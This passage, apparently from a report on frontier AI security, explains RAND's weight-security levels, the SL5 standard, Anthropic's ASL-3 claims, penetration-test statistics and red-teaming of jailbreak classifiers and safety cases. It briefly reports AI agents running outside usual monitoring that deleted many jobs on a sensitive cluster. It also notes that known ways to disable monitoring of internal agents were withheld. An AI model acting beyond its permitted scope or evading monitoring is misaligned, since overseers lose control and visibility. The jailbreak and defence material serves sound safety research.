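| People | A programme to detect insider threats | A more advanced programme, occasional integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| Testing | An elite outside red team with access to design and code | Repeated attempts to extract the weights, and testers who know how intelligence agencies work |
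| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four |

At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker already has some undetected access. Most of the measures therefore limit how many people and how much code can access the weights. At SL4 the developer also stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Confidential computing, for example, uses hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it.

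A cap on outgoing data can slow a thief who has full control of the systems behind it. For example, a hypothetical link limited to one megabyte a second can carry about 86 gigabytes a day, so sending out a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks. Because this defence depends on the size of the file and a physical limit, it can still work after others have failed. But a popular chatbot also has to send out a lot of legitimate text, and the experts argued heatedly about whether such caps work. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use.

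Having the measures in the lower rows of the table does not guarantee the protection described in the first row, and a developer that lacks several of them might achieve the same protection in another way. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and suggests using them to notice when an organisation consistently falls short of what experts would expect at a level.

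A company that says it is at SL3 can therefore mean that it has put the listed measures in place, or that it believes it would stop an OC3 attacker. The first claim is easier to check, but residual risk depends on whether the second is true. Some of the listed measures are also conditional. SL4 calls for confidential computing only "when available", and in mid-2024 RAND did not consider the technology ready for production, so a developer could have met the SL4 list without one of the few measures that the experts overwhelmingly agreed on.

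RAND's researchers listed specific security measures even though they knew such lists can mislead. General security frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. That is reasonable when the organisation bears most of the loss from a theft. When a theft could also harm everyone else, RAND thought it a problem that companies could reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security, so it accepted some rigidity to give them a common reference point.

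### How much weight a level can bear

All of the benchmarks are based on expert judgement. Irregular, the company that co-author Dan Lahav runs, calls them "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and the published scores are roughly the middle of their opinions. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting the level slightly higher and others slightly lower.

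The experts disagreed about whether the SL4 and SL5 measures would provide the intended security. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that meets the SL3 benchmark could already have SL5 security if the first group is right, and no company can reach SL5 if the second is. Some experts also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. An SL2 rating therefore has broad expert support, unlike an SL4 rating, yet developers recommend the highest levels for the most dangerous models.

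A security level also depends on the weakest protection. Strong defences against hacking do not make up for weak ones against bribery, and a badly protected extra copy of the weights can let a thief bypass the other defences. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation on another organisation's premises. If a developer has SL4 protection in its main data centre but SL2 protection at a partner's site, a thief who knows about the partner faces only SL2 protection. Readers of a rating need to know which copies and sites it covers.

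The word "probably" specifies neither a probability nor a period of time. If a developer had a 90% chance of stopping any single operation of a given class, most people would accept that it would "probably" stop that operation. Yet if ten such operations took place independently, it would have only about a 35% chance of stopping them all. RAND makes the same point about its feasibility scores, warning that the chance of a success rises with the number of attempts. The SL4 definition is looser still because it requires stopping only "most" standard operations, and one success is enough because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND's definitions do not specify whether the levels apply to one attempt, a year of attempts or the whole life of a model, so two companies could use the same level for very different amounts of risk.

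Attackers' abilities also change. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very quickly, including deceiving staff, guessing passwords and all five methods specific to AI. Finding and using an unknown software flaw, which scored 1 for amateurs, 2 for lone professionals and 4 for OC3, was not among them. OpenAI says its Astra model can now find many such flaws unaided. OpenAI limits access to that ability, but a thief with a similar tool would no longer fit the amateur's score, however small the budget. Since RAND defines the classes by roughly equivalent capability, one could say that this thief now belongs in OC3 and the definition of SL1 still stands. Even so, the measures listed for SL1 would stop fewer of the people who might attempt a theft.

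Even for 2024, the estimates may have been too low. RAND assumed that capable states had methods unknown to the experts it consulted. It also reported that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, so an estimate based only on known cases would miss much of this activity. Most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A developer would have a much harder task if its own government were willing to use its domestic powers to take them.

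### Why RAND put SL5 out of reach

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and thought that developing and installing the missing defences might take, say, five years. Much of the difficulty comes from public access, because a model that serves customers has to exchange data with the outside world. RAND saw no way for off-the-shelf products and standard practice to secure that exchange against a determined and capable state.

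Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except in production use. The developer mathematically verifies key hardware components, buys hardware only from extremely reliable suppliers or builds its own, and maintains eight independent layers of defence. It also protects the weights to the same standard as the most sensitive US intelligence. RAND recommended developing devices that would hold a model and answer queries without releasing the weights, much as existing devices do for cryptographic keys.

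RAND also expected that developers would need help from the national security community to carry out the whole list, probably for its knowledge as much as its money. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and a company cannot easily design defences against methods that only governments have seen. RAND thought developers could take most of the urgent steps, such as gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, within about a year.

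RAND says the security level a model needs depends on what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere. The report does not specify which models need SL5 or any other level. Developers make that choice in their own frameworks and can state it using RAND's scale.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have tried, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, to turn the top level, SL5, into something a company could build. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began in March 2025 and draws on security staff from leading AI companies, former government officials and data-centre operators. The group aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning they could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft of the standard, version 0.1 (March 2026),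 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, one control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort and lets the organisation choose the qualification. The draft limits unescorted access to the highest of its own five tiers of vetted staff and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. This is much easier for an auditor to work with than RAND's short descriptions, and companies that already follow the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add.

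In the design, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where software can access the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave, and larger transfers use encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. They also find that current AI chips fall short. For example, the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers' threat models leave out physical attacks.

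The design is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get most of a model's value from internal use. It largely avoids the problem that led RAND to judge SL5 out of reach, because a model on a sealed network doesn't have to serve the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. The tradeoffs include limited connectivity and fixed software.

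A developer could not claim SL5 just by meeting every requirement in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues say many other controls are necessary. Where the draft leaves a blank unfilled, each organisation sets its own value. They have not settled whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. They also say the best available methods for detecting malicious content in incoming data do not stop sophisticated attackers.

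The draft is also weak on outside checking. It sets a demanding specification for secure rooms, adapted from the US intelligence community's rules, but has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the rooms.

### Levels for algorithmic insights

A thief can benefit from a developer's techniques for training and running models even without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen method could save a rival years of work.

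The researchers kept the five attacker classes and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They drew on 20 experts, a workshop and a literature search, and listed 44 attack methods, six of them specific to insights, including the risk from former employees. The process was somewhat more systematic than in 2024. Experts judged how feasible each attack was and whether defenders could mitigate it, and the researchers compared the two results to find levels that were too weak or too strong. The result is still expert opinion, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe their benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

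Insights are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from explaining a secret in a few sentences. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even amateurs could use several of the attack methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, because these depend on the defender's mistakes. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice. ISL4 and ISL5 could involve shielded facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and may again need government support.

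The researchers who extended the scale rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and say that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time, so "SL4" alone no longer identifies what the company is protecting. For a threshold about helping amateurs make known weapons, the weight level matters more, because a thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a training method is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. For a threshold about automated AI research, the likely thief is a rival developer or a state that has all of these, so a rating that covers only the weights omits much of what the thief would want.

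## Finding evidence that model weights are protected to the stated level

When a developer says its model weights are protected to a certain level, it is predicting that a certain class of attacker would fail to steal them. Outsiders have to judge that prediction from indirect evidence, such as published lists of controls and the results of staged attacks. They also need to know exactly which attackers the developer says it can stop.

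### What the companies claim

Anthropic has published three accounts of its weight security under ASL-3. The first, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, came out when Anthropic adopted the standard in May 2025. The other two are appendices to its Risk Reports. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the later appendix.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
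|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers Anthropic aims to stop | Hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted attacks by states | Most non-state attackers, unsophisticated insiders | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies |
| Attackers outside the claim | Sophisticated or state-recruited insiders, states that target the company, about ten other groups with similar means | Much the same | Sophisticated insiders, states with new methods of attack |
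| Controls described | A selection from more than 100 new ones | Ten | The same ten |
| Details withheld | The full set of controls | Part of one control's description, and a whole appendix on an unstated subject | Caveats on six of the ten controls |

On RAND's scale, this amounts to a claim of SL2 plus the part of SL3 that concerns criminal gangs. Anthropic wrote in February that stopping the excluded attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved", and added in August that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

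Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives several reasons. New computing sites with uneven security add places to attack, and models improve faster than defences do. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive when Anthropic vets customers more strictly and makes it harder for rivals to train a copycat model on Claude's outputs. The same ten controls could therefore give less protection in August than in February. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions although it now holds Model 2, its stronger unreleased model, whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad.

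The published policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind reveal less about current security. OpenAI's list of required practices and Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL2 show what security each company thinks a model needs, but they are not evidence that the company has it in place.

### The insiders excluded in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, it had amended a footnote in its policy to exclude every "sophisticated" insider, not only those working for a state. Anthropic listed the change in its update log as a "minor revision". It defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covers insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, while basic insiders cannot get into those systems.

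Critics objected that this could cover a large share of the technical staff, since nobody outside the company knew how many people could make such a request. They also doubted that a company could stop organised criminals without stopping these insiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic's two-person rule partly addresses this concern, because a hacker with one stolen account still needs a second employee's approval to reach the weights. A real employee needs the same approval but is much better placed to persuade a colleague to give it.

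Critics were more suspicious of the timing than the wording. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, so they suspected that its defences met the new standard but not the old one. They acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, and outsiders had no way to tell which explanation was right.

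Anthropic argued that amateurs were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. It also said that the danger from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job did not depend on theft. Critics found this last argument weak because a less careful rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. They had a better case here than on weapons, since a rival developer has the computers and engineers to use a stolen model.

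One commenter defended late changes in general, arguing that a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. But eight days gave outsiders almost no time to test that conclusion before Anthropic relied on it.

The change also made employees' judgment less useful as evidence. Security-minded employees can judge their company's defences by asking how easily they could take the weights themselves. Once the company stops claiming to resist them, an employee who sees an easy way to do it has found nothing that contradicts the company's claim. Anthropic said when it activated the standard that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders, but fifteen months later its claim still did not cover them.

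Critics have also argued over whether the excluded group includes technicians at the cloud companies that host the weights. The standard refers to "internal employees" and requires partners to have equivalent controls, which suggests that these technicians are not excluded. But a technician with physical access to the machines poses a similar problem.

### Lists of controls and certificates

The weakest evidence is a list of controls, because it rests on the company's word and leaves out how strong each control is. Anthropic lists ten, including hardware keys for logging in, a ban on unapproved software and a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. An outsider can compare these with RAND's benchmarks, but Anthropic presents the list as a selection, so if a measure that RAND calls for at SL3 is missing, the company may lack it or may not have mentioned it.

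How well a limit on outgoing data protects model weights depends on the rate. Copying a two-terabyte model would take weeks at one megabyte a second, but under four minutes at ten gigabytes a second. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limit "preliminary" and expected that "over time" the rates would become low enough to make theft before detection very difficult. In February 2026 it claimed only that the limit made large thefts slower and easier to detect.

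A control can also have exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, acknowledging that some did not apply everywhere. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just inside the 5–10% that its standard anticipated. That figure is easy to check, but it measures effort, and a well-staffed team can still miss a vulnerability.

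A general security certificate is somewhat better evidence because an outsider has checked the company's security. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over a period, usually several months to a year, and gives an opinion on whether they worked as the company described. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, and an auditor checks that it follows this process.

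These checks can catch a company that ignores its written policy. They do not require anyone to try to steal the weights, nor do they require the company to say which class of attacker it expects to stop. A certificate may cover the customer-facing product but not the research cluster that holds a copy of the model, so a reader has to look at its scope.

Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard, which aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers, named SOC 2 as a form of outside validation. The company then cited SOC 2 in support of ASL-3 as well, so the certificate does not help distinguish the two levels.

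### Tests by staff and by outsiders

Tests can show that a control works, and a company's own staff can run them constantly. Anthropic's engineers write automatic checks to confirm that new code has not broken a security rule. For example, if two machines should never exchange traffic, a test verifies that they can't. These checks are good at catching a control that has stopped working without anyone noticing. But they only cover rules that somebody thought to write down, and the people who designed a defence tend to overlook its weaknesses.

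Outside penetration testers, whom a company hires to break in, bring different habits and have less reason to protect anyone's reputation. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, which was more demanding than the claim it later made for ASL-3. Its 2025 report confirmed that it used penetration testers and that third-party audits of its early ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement. The report did not say how many attacks the testers tried, how long they had or whether any of them reached the weights. It therefore suggests that Anthropic takes testing seriously, but readers cannot use it to judge how well the protections held up.

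A test supports a claimed security level only if it imitates the attackers that level is meant to stop. For the part of SL3 that covers criminals, that means about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and a large AI company could pay for such a test. SL4 is much harder to test because no hired team has the legal cover of a state, and a realistic commercial test of SL5 is impossible.

If the testers get the weights, the defence clearly did not hold against people with their resources. Failure is harder to interpret, and how much it proves depends on how many times they tried.

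### The arithmetic of attacks that fail

Suppose that every realistic attack by one class of thief has the same unknown chance *p* of reaching the weights, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is

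*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

RAND's SL3 requires a system that can "probably" stop its attackers. If that means more than half the time, a company needs to run at least five test attacks, all of which fail, to show it with 95% confidence. Three failed attacks are not enough, because at that confidence level they are still consistent with attackers who succeed more than half the time.

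The bound is a worst case, so the true success rate after three failed attempts may be close to zero. A company with other good evidence, such as a careful review of its design, can reasonably believe that it is. But that belief then rests mostly on that evidence, and an outsider who has not seen it can't be as confident.

Even if every test attempt to steal the weights fails, real thieves may still succeed because they can keep trying. After 59 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 5%. At that rate, ten real operations would have a 40% chance of at least one success.

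No company is likely to run 59 such tests. At $1 million each, they would cost $59 million. If each lasted three months and they ran one after another, the series would take almost 15 years, and by then the company would have replaced most of the systems that the first testers attacked.

Real tests are not independent either. A company may hire the same firm repeatedly, and different firms often use similar tools and stop at the same contractual limits. If ten tests tried only three distinct approaches, the bound should be closer to 63% than to 26%. Repairs also complicate the count. When a company fixes a hole that a tester found, the earlier tests apply to the old system rather than the repaired one, though the repaired one is probably safer.

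Hired testers are also weaker than a state because they obey the law. They can send staff a fake login page, but they cannot threaten an engineer's family or spend three years placing an agent in the company. RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation had more than an 80% chance of getting an agent hired. Passing a test that left out this method is not evidence that a company could stop it.

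Companies can make up some of the difference by giving the testers a head start. A team that begins with the design documents, the source code and an ordinary employee's account skips months of work that a real attacker would have to do. If it still fails, that is stronger evidence of security than several failed attempts from the open internet. RAND's SL3 benchmark specifies testers with access to design and code largely for this reason.

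### The record of incidents

Real incidents involve attackers who are not limited by a contract. One confirmed theft of weights by a criminal gang would disprove a claim to SL3. Having no known thefts is much weaker evidence, because a theft may have gone undetected.

A lack of known incidents is therefore evidence of security only to the extent that the company's monitoring would have detected them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who set AI agents to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's usual monitoring. One agent deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It thinks the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying files would have deleted nothing, so a theft might have gone unnoticed. The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked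 the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of such clusters.

Readers can learn more from near misses than from a statement that no one stole anything. For example, when contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said that they had not reached the weights. It would help to know how far each known intruder got, which control stopped them and how long the company took to notice.

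An incident at Google, which many people consider one of the industry's leaders in security, supports the worry about insiders. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, recalled that an engineer there had walked out with more than 500 documents on chip design. The engineer took documents, not weights, but a company that claims to stop only outsiders and basic insiders does not promise to prevent a similar theft by someone with access to its models.

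### Outside estimates of where companies stand

In the same talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were "just finishing SL2" and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting some SL4 work, and that some companies were much lower. She did not place individual companies on the scale, and she stressed that none of this was publicly stated.

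Her task force had about 40 members from across the industry, so she was better informed than most outsiders. But her May 2025 estimate was one expert's impression, and she did not describe any test or audit behind it. It roughly fits Anthropic's account of ASL-3 from the same month, although one developer's claim can't confirm an estimate about most developers.

Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that no frontier developer can stop the strongest states implies a rough ceiling on developers' security of SL3, or perhaps part of SL4. This is consistent with Thiergart's remark about SL4 work, since a company can install some SL4 measures long before it can stop the attackers they are meant for. But Anthropic doesn't run its competitors' systems, and it had some interest in the conclusion, because its own shortfall looks less like a failing if every developer shares it.

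Both estimates may now be out of date. Thiergart mentioned that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Attackers have had much better models since then, so a company that has not improved its security since May 2025 may now rank lower on the scale.

### What companies can publish safely

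Developers have reason to keep some security details secret. A thief would benefit from knowing which sites hold copies of the weights, which employees can approve access, which systems are exempt from a rule and which flaws the company has yet to fix. Anthropic withheld the known ways to switch off the monitoring of its internal AI agents, partly to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn them.

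Other details are much less sensitive. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century, holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some controls on model weights come close to this. A thief who knows the hard physical limit on the speed of outgoing data still has to wait, so a company could publish that limit. It could keep secret the speed that triggers an alarm, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it. In 2024 Anthropic published a plan to plant fake weights as bait. Disclosing this would do little harm as long as intruders could not tell the fake weights from the real ones.

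The six redacted caveats in the August appendix are a harder case. Each may describe a gap that a thief could use, so Anthropic may be right to hide them. But because readers don't know which controls the caveats apply to, they can't fully rely on any of the ten controls. Anthropic could say how many of the caveats are serious enough to affect its overall claim without describing them, or let an outside reviewer who has read them do so.

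Test results are the most useful information that companies could publish with little downside. For each test, a company could give the date, the class of attacker, the team's size, time and starting access, and whether the team reached the weights. A thief would learn little from hearing that ten professionals spent three months on the attempt, starting from an ordinary employee's account, and failed. If they succeeded, the company would have to fix the hole before publishing the result, but a review that comes out every three to six months could usually wait for the fix.

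## Finding evidence that deployment safeguards prevent misuse

Simulating an attack on a model's deployment safeguards is much easier than simulating a theft of its weights. A tester needs only an account and some time, so developers and governments have run thousands of hours of tests and published many of the results. These results are hard to interpret because someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot is still a long way from having a weapon, and a tester who fails may be less determined than a real criminal.

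### How the layers work together

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a typical set of layered safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that widely known universal jailbreaks could get past the trained refusals of most models at the time, so it added classifiers. These run while the customer waits, so they have to be fast and cheap to run. Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that the fast ones missed. Anthropic also vets the customers it exempts from the classifiers and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. Its bug bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak, though a deeper flaw may take weeks or months to fix.

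The slower safeguards act only after the model has answered, so they can prevent a catastrophe only if the attacker still needs help by the time somebody notices the misuse. Anthropic assumed that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It conceded that its protection was weaker against people who needed only a little guidance, or whose approach to a weapon differed from the ones it had studied.

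Together, the layers of safeguards have to support the claim that access to the model does not make a stated group of people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The claim can hold even if some harmful answers get through, as long as they don't add up to a usable plan. In 2025 Anthropic interpreted its own standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals make such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in their path. It rejected a stricter reading, under which the safeguards would have to work every time or also cover unlikely routes, because it judged the burden out of proportion to the benefit.

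Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low". If a model lacks the dangerous ability, the developer can argue from capability tests alone. If it has the ability, the developer needs evidence that the safeguards work.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

In early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and works with their developers, proposed a procedure for gathering evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps, and AISI also issued a short template for developers to fill in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, follows these steps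 for an imaginary company and sets out the argument the company might make. Anthropic's report of the same month has its own headings but covers much of the same material.

| Step | Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Novices must not add more than a set amount of expected harm | Significant obstacles on the likeliest routes for people with basic scientific training |
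| Describe the safeguards | Refusals, identity checks, classifiers, bans, a bounty and daily repairs | Refusals, classifiers, later monitoring, vetting, a bounty, threat intelligence and repairs |
| Gather evidence | Red-teaming, converted into an estimate of harm | Red-teaming, automated tests and a trial of rapid repair |
| Plan checks after release | Continuous red-teaming and a fix within one month | Continued monitoring, with corrective action within 30 days of learning of a serious change |
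| Justify sufficiency | A structured set of claims, each with its evidence | A judgement on each of seven ways an attacker might get lasting help |

A developer that first states the requirement can't easily lower it later to fit disappointing results. The last step is harder, because the developer has to explain why, say, 50 hours of effort is enough. Anthropic relied on judgement to decide how much effort was enough, while Clymer and colleagues tried to calculate it.

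### From red-team hours to expected harm

The imaginary developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded model adds less expected harm per year than a threshold, *T*. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count a project as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

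Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get each further answer. It grades answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as good as the unguarded model would give. Banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them carry on, tells them when they would have lost the account and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the size of the penalty by working out how long a banned novice would take to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

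An "uplift model" then converts the hours into harm. For any scenario,

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × the average chance that an attempt succeeds,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success rises with the time a novice puts in, so the average depends on how long people persist. The developer works this out for a world without the model and a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

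Experts estimate the chance of success with an unguarded model, *p*, partly from capability tests. The red team's results turn it into the chance with safeguards, *p*′:

*p*′(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is how many requests a novice would make per month with an unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. In words, safeguards delay attackers but do not change their plans. (The printed formula for harm without the model also contains *p*, apparently by mistake, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for that case.)

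Suppose, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that novices make ten attempts a year and that each success kills 1,000 people. With an unguarded model, a novice would make 20 harmful requests a month. The red team needs eight hours to get each request past the safeguards, so 20 requests would take 160 hours, or one working month. Each month of progress therefore requires another month of evasion, and a novice who works for four months with the safeguarded model gets as far as one who works for two months with the unguarded model.

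| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.41% | 2.8% | 0.82% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 41 | 280 | 82 |

The 0.2% in the first row is an invented chance of success after one month with the unguarded model. The unguarded model adds 239 expected deaths a year, and the safeguarded model 41. If the threshold is 50, the developer can release the safeguarded model.

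This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts, which red teaming cannot determine. With 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the model with the same safeguards adds 82 deaths and fails.

How the red team's effort is spread across requests matters even more. Suppose a novice can find a universal jailbreak in 50 hours, about a third of a working month, and the safeguards block none of their requests after that. If the chance of success changes steadily between the points in the table, the average chance rises to about 2.5%, and the model adds about 205 deaths a year. The safeguards then prevent only about a seventh of the harm the model would add without them. Critics of red-teaming figures similarly argue that a week's delay would hardly matter to someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

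### Why the argument depends on repair

Clymer and colleagues require the developer to keep looking for jailbreaks after release, including on black markets, and to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold. When they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk rose gradually, because even attackers with full access need time, and took three months to cross the threshold. A one-month limit was therefore short enough in that example.

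The month is an arbitrary figure, as they acknowledge, and the approach suits only slow projects. If a jailbreak allowed someone to cause great harm within days, a month would be far too long. They also assume that news of a jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak spreads on the internet.

Most of the evidence in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is expert opinion. Experts have to agree that the test requests are representative, that the uplift model errs on the side of caution and that the studied route is the only important one. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with very uncertain inputs but think it is more useful than no model. Anthropic disagreed that month. It wrote that nobody could yet quantify the risk using solid real-world statistics, and it used a qualitative standard. The invented example gives some support to both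 sides. Its total doubles if the guessed number of attempts doubles, so the total is unreliable, but the calculation shows that a one-off jailbreak matters far more than an obstacle on every request.

Anthropic's 2025 argument also depended on fixing jailbreaks. It judged the greatest danger to be a publicly known universal jailbreak that preserved most of the model's ability, and it expected such jailbreaks to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Over a six-month project, that is at most 18 to 36 days. The interruptions would seriously hinder an attacker who needs continuous advice, but would matter much less to one who can save questions for days when a jailbreak works. Anthropic added that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse, and that it would consider more burdensome measures if jailbreaks turned out to be available more often.

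The best published evidence on repairing safeguards comes from an Anthropic experiment with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Anthropic split the prompts by date, used a language model to write variations on the attacks in the older half, and trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of the attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic warned that deploying it could take days. The newer attacks came from the same testing programme as the older ones, so the experiment shows that a repair can stop similar attacks. Anthropic accepted that some future methods would probably bypass this defence entirely.

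### Classifiers against human testers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in early 2025, reports the first large test of guarding a model with classifiers trained on written rules. Anthropic invited 405 outside testers to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. None of them found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Separately, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

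Anthropic then ran a public jailbreak challenge for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic gives 339 as the number who got past the first question, so the total may have been higher. Four participants got through all eight questions, and one of them used a single universal jailbreak. Each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50, and they shared $55,000.

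A system similar to one that had withstood 3,000 hours of attacks failed within a week when more people attacked it. The safeguards still made success rare, and even successful testers had difficulty. One who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the eighth.

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreaks weakened the model, because successful answers contained less relevant detail than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, the successful answers earned about 70% of the unguarded model's score. But Anthropic points out that testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to look for more detail. On one question, the successful answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model.

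The challenge also didn't test the classifiers that Anthropic deployed, which were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they could have been easier to defeat. Anthropic instead tested its release candidate on a set of earlier successful attacks. The candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the first study. This test doesn't measure how well the new version would block attacks that hadn't yet been discovered.

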